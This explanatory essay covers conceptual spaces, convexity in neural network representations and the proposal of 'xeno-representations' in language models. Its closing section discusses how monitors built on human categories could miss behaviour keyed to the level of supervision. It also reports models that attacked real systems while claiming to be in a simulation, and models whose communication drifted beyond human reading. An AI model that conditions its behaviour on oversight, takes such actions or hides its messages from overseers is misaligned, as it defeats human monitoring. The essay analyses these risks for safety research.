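*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) sorts information into domains such as colour, size and taste. Each domain is a space in which similar things are close together. Colour, for example, has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. An adjective such as "red" covers a region of one domain, while a noun such as "apple" combines regions from several, including colour, shape and weight.

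Gärdenfors's central claim is that natural properties form convex regions. A region is convex if every point on the straight line between any two of its members is also a member, as in a disc but not a crescent. If the claim is right, no language should have a single word for "green or orange", for instance, because that word would cover two separate areas of colour space. Gärdenfors cites a study of colour terms that strongly supports this, and *Spaces in the Brain* (2016) adds tastes and vowels as categories that tend to be convex.

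Convex regions also follow from a simple way of learning. Suppose a child averages the few examples of each concept she has met to get a prototype, p, and then assigns every new item x to the nearest prototype. An item is nearer to p than to a rival prototype q if

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖², which simplifies to 2(q − p) · x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

The simplified condition is linear in x, so if two points satisfy it, every point between them does too. The same holds for every other rival, so each concept's region is convex. Gärdenfors suggests convexity helps explain how children can learn words from so few examples.

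Convexity only covers points between two members of the same concept, while the nearest-prototype rule also covers points between two concepts. On a scale of hues with red at 0 and blue at 10, the midpoint is equally far from both prototypes, so it is a borderline case if there are no others. If purple is a third prototype at 5, everything from 2.5 to 7.5 is purple, and the midpoint is a typical example of it. The rule assigns even the most remote point to some concept, so a region can belong to no concept only if concepts have a limited reach. With a reach of 2 and no purple, the hues between 2 and 8 belong to no concept. What the midpoint is therefore depends on which other concepts are nearby and how far concepts extend, as well as on the two ends.

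One objection is that distances between concepts change with context. *What Homophones Say about Words* gives the example of a Ferrari, which seems closer to a Volkswagen Beetle than to a diamond until someone asks about price. Gärdenfors allows for this by giving each domain a weight that varies with attention. Changing the weights can move the borders between concepts. But it stretches the space evenly along each dimension, so a point on the straight line between two others stays on the line between them.

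### Convex regions in trained networks

A straight line passes through a convex region at most once. If a network's categories are convex, a straight path between two of them can pass through a third, but it can't return to a category it has left.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in two ways, in networks for photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, blood cells and movements recorded by wrist sensors. For the first measure, they chose two examples that the network put in the same class, placed ten points on the straight line between their activations and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of points that stayed in the class. For the second, they linked each example's activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links between two members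 of a class, and counted how many stops along it belonged to the class. This measure allows for regions that follow a curved manifold.

Both scores were well above chance in all five areas, and they generally rose when the researchers trained the networks further on the classes in question. The results for earlier layers are more informative than those for the last layer, where the straight-line result is guaranteed. The last layer gives each class a score that is linear in the activation and picks the class with the highest score, so its regions are convex for the same reason as regions around prototypes.

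The researchers also asked whether classes that were more convex before this further training were easier to recognise afterwards. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.24 for the two measures, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation. These 2023 figures support only a weak tendency, although Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university news article about the study's publication in Nature Communications, states without qualification that more convex regions make a model learn better.

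Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, ran a smaller test on 25 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single class. The straight path stayed in the class for all 25 pairs at the last layer, but for only 14 at an early one. For the other 11, they found a curved path that stayed in the class. These curved paths are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers adjusted each one until the classifier gave the right answer, and classifiers also give confident answers to meaningless images.

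A region can be convex in a network without matching how people see similarity. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared convexity with human answers to an odd-one-out task. People saw three pictures, such as an apple, a lemon and a car, and chose the one that differed most. For each network, the researchers paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people 33 per cent of the time, and people matched each other 67 per cent of the time. The table shows the last layer of six networks before and after further training to classify photographs.

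| Network | Convexity before (%) | Convexity after (%) | Match with people before (%) | Match with people after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5 | 72.5 | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| ViT large | 58.7 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 44.5 |
| BEiT base | 20.5 | 64.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| BEiT large | 20.2 | 71.7 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| data2vec base | 40.2 | 66.3 | 41.2 | 33.8 |
| data2vec large | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41.8 | 35.4 |

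Convexity rose in every network, but the match with people rose in some and fell in others, in one case almost to chance. In the first half of each network, the two measures rose together from layer to layer, and the middle layers matched people best.

These experiments used only classes that people had already defined, such as "dog" or "blood platelet", so they would not have revealed a convex region that matched no human category.

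### Learning what lies between two things

Master's students come between undergraduates and doctoral students, so someone who knows that both are exempt from a tax can guess that master's students are too. In *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, Derrac and Schockaert (2015) tried to learn such relations from text. They define b as conceptually between a and c if b has every natural property that a and c share. If natural properties are convex regions, b meets this definition exactly when it lies on the straight line from a to c.

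Researchers collected the tags on 22.8 million Flickr photographs and built a space in which types of place with similar tags are close together. Hardly any type of place lies exactly on a line between two others, so they measured how far each was from the line. In this space, they found bog between heath and wetland, abbey between castle and chapel, and bookshop between shopping mall and newsstand.

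Other results were less convincing. The method put "conservatory" between "greenhouse" and "playhouse", probably because the word can mean either a glass room or a school of music or drama, and its tags mix the two. It also put "restaurant" between "Thai restaurant" and "Vietnamese restaurant", but "restaurant" is a more general concept, much as a language model might treat a mixture of apples and bananas as "fruit".

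Derrac and Schockaert then used betweenness to sort places into categories. Their program correctly classed a vet's surgery as a professional service because it lay between an animal shelter and an emergency room. A program that copied the category of the most similar place got it wrong, because the most similar place it found was a photography lab. But a version that checked only whether three places were roughly in line, in any order, usually did as well as one that required the new place to be in the middle. Convexity doesn't explain this, because it applies only to points between the two ends. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing each place with two others instead of one.

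To compare the program with people, researchers showed annotators statements such as "church is a kind of building" and checked the answers against OpenCYC, a database of everyday knowledge.

| Judge | Correct overall (%) | "Yes" answers that were right (%) | True members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar place | 59.1 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| Betweenness | 67.1 | 54.0 | 37.1 |
| One person | 67.5 | 52.8 | 62.0 |
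| Majority of people | 70.4 | 55.7 | 74.0 |

The betweenness program was about as accurate as one person but missed many more members. The standard was uneven, since OpenCYC counts a control tower as a building but not a vacant house. The experiment tested whether betweenness leads to sensible categories, but it did not test whether people would place a bog between a heath and a wetland.

### Why a pet fish is not halfway between a pet and a fish

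When people combine two concepts, the result often doesn't lie between them. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised this problem in 1981 with the example of a pet fish. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it isn't a typical pet or a typical fish. This rules out the simple idea that nothing can be more typical of a combination than of either part. If a guppy scored 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, that rule would give it at most 0.3 as a pet fish, but most people would put it close to 1.

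Averaging does no better. Suppose a typical pet is a dog 60 centimetres long and a typical fish is a cod 80 centimetres long. Every point on the line between them represents an animal 60 to 80 centimetres long, and the midpoint is a 70-centimetre animal that is half furry and half scaly. A guppy is only a few centimetres long, so no point on the line matches its size. Combinations can also acquire features that neither part usually has, an effect the psychologist James Hampton later studied. For example, people expect a pet fish to live in a tank, but they don't expect this of most pets or most fish.

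In Gärdenfors's terms, "pet fish" is the overlap of two regions. As Tětková and colleagues point out, the overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so "pet fish" is an ordinary concept, but it lies near the edge of both regions instead of between their centres. An experimenter who interpolated from "pet" to "fish" could therefore miss this familiar combination and find only creatures that nobody has thought of.

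The effect of one concept on another may also differ from case to case. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the vector for a word moves in 23 language models when the prompt draws attention to, say, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The movement differed from word to word, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. They did not test combinations such as "pet fish", but if "pet" works similarly, no single "pet" vector could turn both "fish" into "pet fish" and "rock" into "pet rock".

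### Between the smell of rain and type inference

People easily understand guppies and mermaids, wherever these lie in a space. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) instead considers distinctions that a language model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these xeno-representations. If M is the set of all distinctions that a model uses and H is the subset that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are M without H.

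One example from Pierucci and colleagues is the midpoint between the smell of rain and type inference, which is how a programming language determines whether a value is, say, a number or text. Love and hate have familiar states between them, such as affection and indifference, but people have no scale connecting the smell of rain to type inference. A model can represent both in the same space, so a midpoint exists. Pierucci and colleagues say that its existence is not interesting in itself, but that it would become relevant if it occupied a stable region, took part in later computation, changed the output systematically or responded consistently to steering. They report no experiment on this midpoint.

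These conditions need to be stricter than they sound. In models with stable regions, most of a path has the meaning of one end or the other, so a point can be stable because the model treats it as one of the ends, such as the smell of rain. A better candidate would have its own region, with a border on each side. Systematic output isn't enough either, because GPT-J reliably defined many random vectors as a member of a group. The point's effects would also have to be specific to it, and differ both from an average of the two ends' effects and from answers that suit both ends.

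Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the intervention with random ones of the same size, checking that it hasn't merely made the text less fluent, and confirming its effects on new data with a procedure fixed in advance. Even then, a clear effect would show only that the model uses the state, and someone might still find an ordinary description of it.

They also suggest that the most interesting cases may not lie between two concepts. Another hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a broken promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. People might call this "a surprise that changes what came before", but the model could be grouping the cases by something more exact. The types of xeno-representation they name are also hypothetical. One of these, the "echoid", would make distant words more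 likely to share a feature of their spelling. That would be an odd thing for a model to represent, but the description is complete and easy to understand.

### More properties than descriptions

Part of the case for xeno-representations is a counting argument. Pierucci and colleagues treat any set of a model's possible internal states as a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions can be put in a numbered list. If the model has infinitely many possible states, some properties have no description. We can construct one by assigning a different state to each description and including that state in the new property exactly when the property the description names leaves it out. The new property then differs in at least one state from every property that has a description.

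Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties, one for each set of states. Listing its states would describe any property, but most of the lists would be far too long to use. A network with only 1,024 states has about 10³⁰⁸ properties. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are only about 10¹⁴⁸ texts of up to 100 characters, so such texts can describe fewer than one property in 10¹⁶⁰.

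But a thermostat whose sensor has 1,024 possible readings has just as many properties, and it uses only one of them, whether the room is colder than the setting. The unused properties don't give it concepts beyond human understanding. The argument proves that properties without a short description exist, but not that any model uses one. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They note that most of these properties are arbitrary cuts through the space, and leave it to experiments to determine which ones a trained model represents.

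The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant, because any property that a network computes has a finite description. One such description lists all the network's weights and states which layer to look at and what to measure there. It would be on the numbered list, even though it might run to billions of numbers and explain nothing to a reader. Counting descriptions therefore can't settle whether people can understand what a model uses, which is the question that matters here.

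Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument when they describe how researchers search for concepts. In most methods, researchers start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "sentiment", and look for something in the model that matches it. When they start without labels, they often judge the results by whether people can name them. Researchers may therefore keep finding familiar concepts partly because of how they search, as in the tests of convexity. This is a good reason to search differently, but it isn't evidence of what a different search would find.

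### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose making up new words to teach human concepts to machines and machine concepts to people. They demonstrate this with one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

Both words stand for ideas that people already had, as do the new words in the follow-up described earlier, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Teaching machine concepts to people is harder, because people have to do the learning. If someone labels an unexplained pattern in a model "blorp", the label becomes a concept only when people can tell which new cases are blorps.

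People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English uses "blue" for both, but English speakers can easily tell the two apart after seeing a few samples. To show that a machine concept is also an unnamed concept that people already have, researchers could show people a few examples that activate it and a few that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. If different people sort the new examples in the same way, and their answers match the model's activations, they have the concept.

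Other concepts take effort to learn. Few people understand eigenvalues without a course in linear algebra, but many can learn to use them correctly on problems they haven't seen. Evidence that people can learn a machine concept would be steady improvement over days or weeks of practice, tested on new examples so that they couldn't succeed by memorising the old ones. Gärdenfors's theory suggests that people should need only a few examples to learn a region that is convex in the space of human similarity, while a region that is convex only in the network's space could look to them like a random collection. The networks whose regions became more convex while their match with people fell show that the two spaces can diverge.

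Showing that a concept is beyond human understanding is much harder, because people may fail to learn it for many other reasons. The teaching may have been poor, or the examples may not have shown the relevant information. For example, a feature that depends on how a text is divided into tokens would baffle readers who see only ordinary words, but they might understand it at once if the token boundaries were marked. Researchers would need a pattern that has a well-established role in the model and that different people repeatedly fail to learn, even with different teaching methods. The same methods would also have to succeed with human concepts of similar complexity. Even this evidence would support the claim only for the people and methods tested.

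Someone might use a computer to predict a pattern's effects without being able to recognise the pattern unaided. This practical ability falls between understanding the pattern and failing to understand it. Whether it counts as having an "adequate" concept depends on how we define "adequate", a word that the definition of a xeno-representation relies on.

### Monitoring with human categories

Pierucci and colleagues think xeno-representations would matter for the safety of AI systems. Researchers test models for behaviour they can define in advance, such as deception, power seeking or deliberate underperformance. A model's actions might depend instead on an internal distinction that combines, for example, how closely it is supervised, which tools it has and how near it is to finishing a task. A monitor designed to detect only deception could miss that distinction. Pierucci and colleagues recommend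 keeping the familiar tests and also searching for stable internal patterns that predict actions, whether or not anyone can name the patterns.

Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. The company had told Claude models that they were in simulated security exercises without internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the situation clearer did not reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. "Simulation" and "belief" are ordinary human concepts, and the difficulty was finding out how they applied to the model.

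They expect the risk to be greater when models train together, because models can be rewarded for cooperating successfully even if people can't follow their messages. They cite an experiment in which models that had learned human language drifted away from it once their reward depended only on the task. This drift doesn't necessarily produce new concepts, since two models could use nonsense words for familiar ones such as "left" and "right".

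An unnamed pattern is useful for monitoring if it predicts harmful actions in new situations better than the named patterns do. We don't need to settle first whether it is a concept that people lack, and it remains useful even if someone later finds an ordinary word for it.
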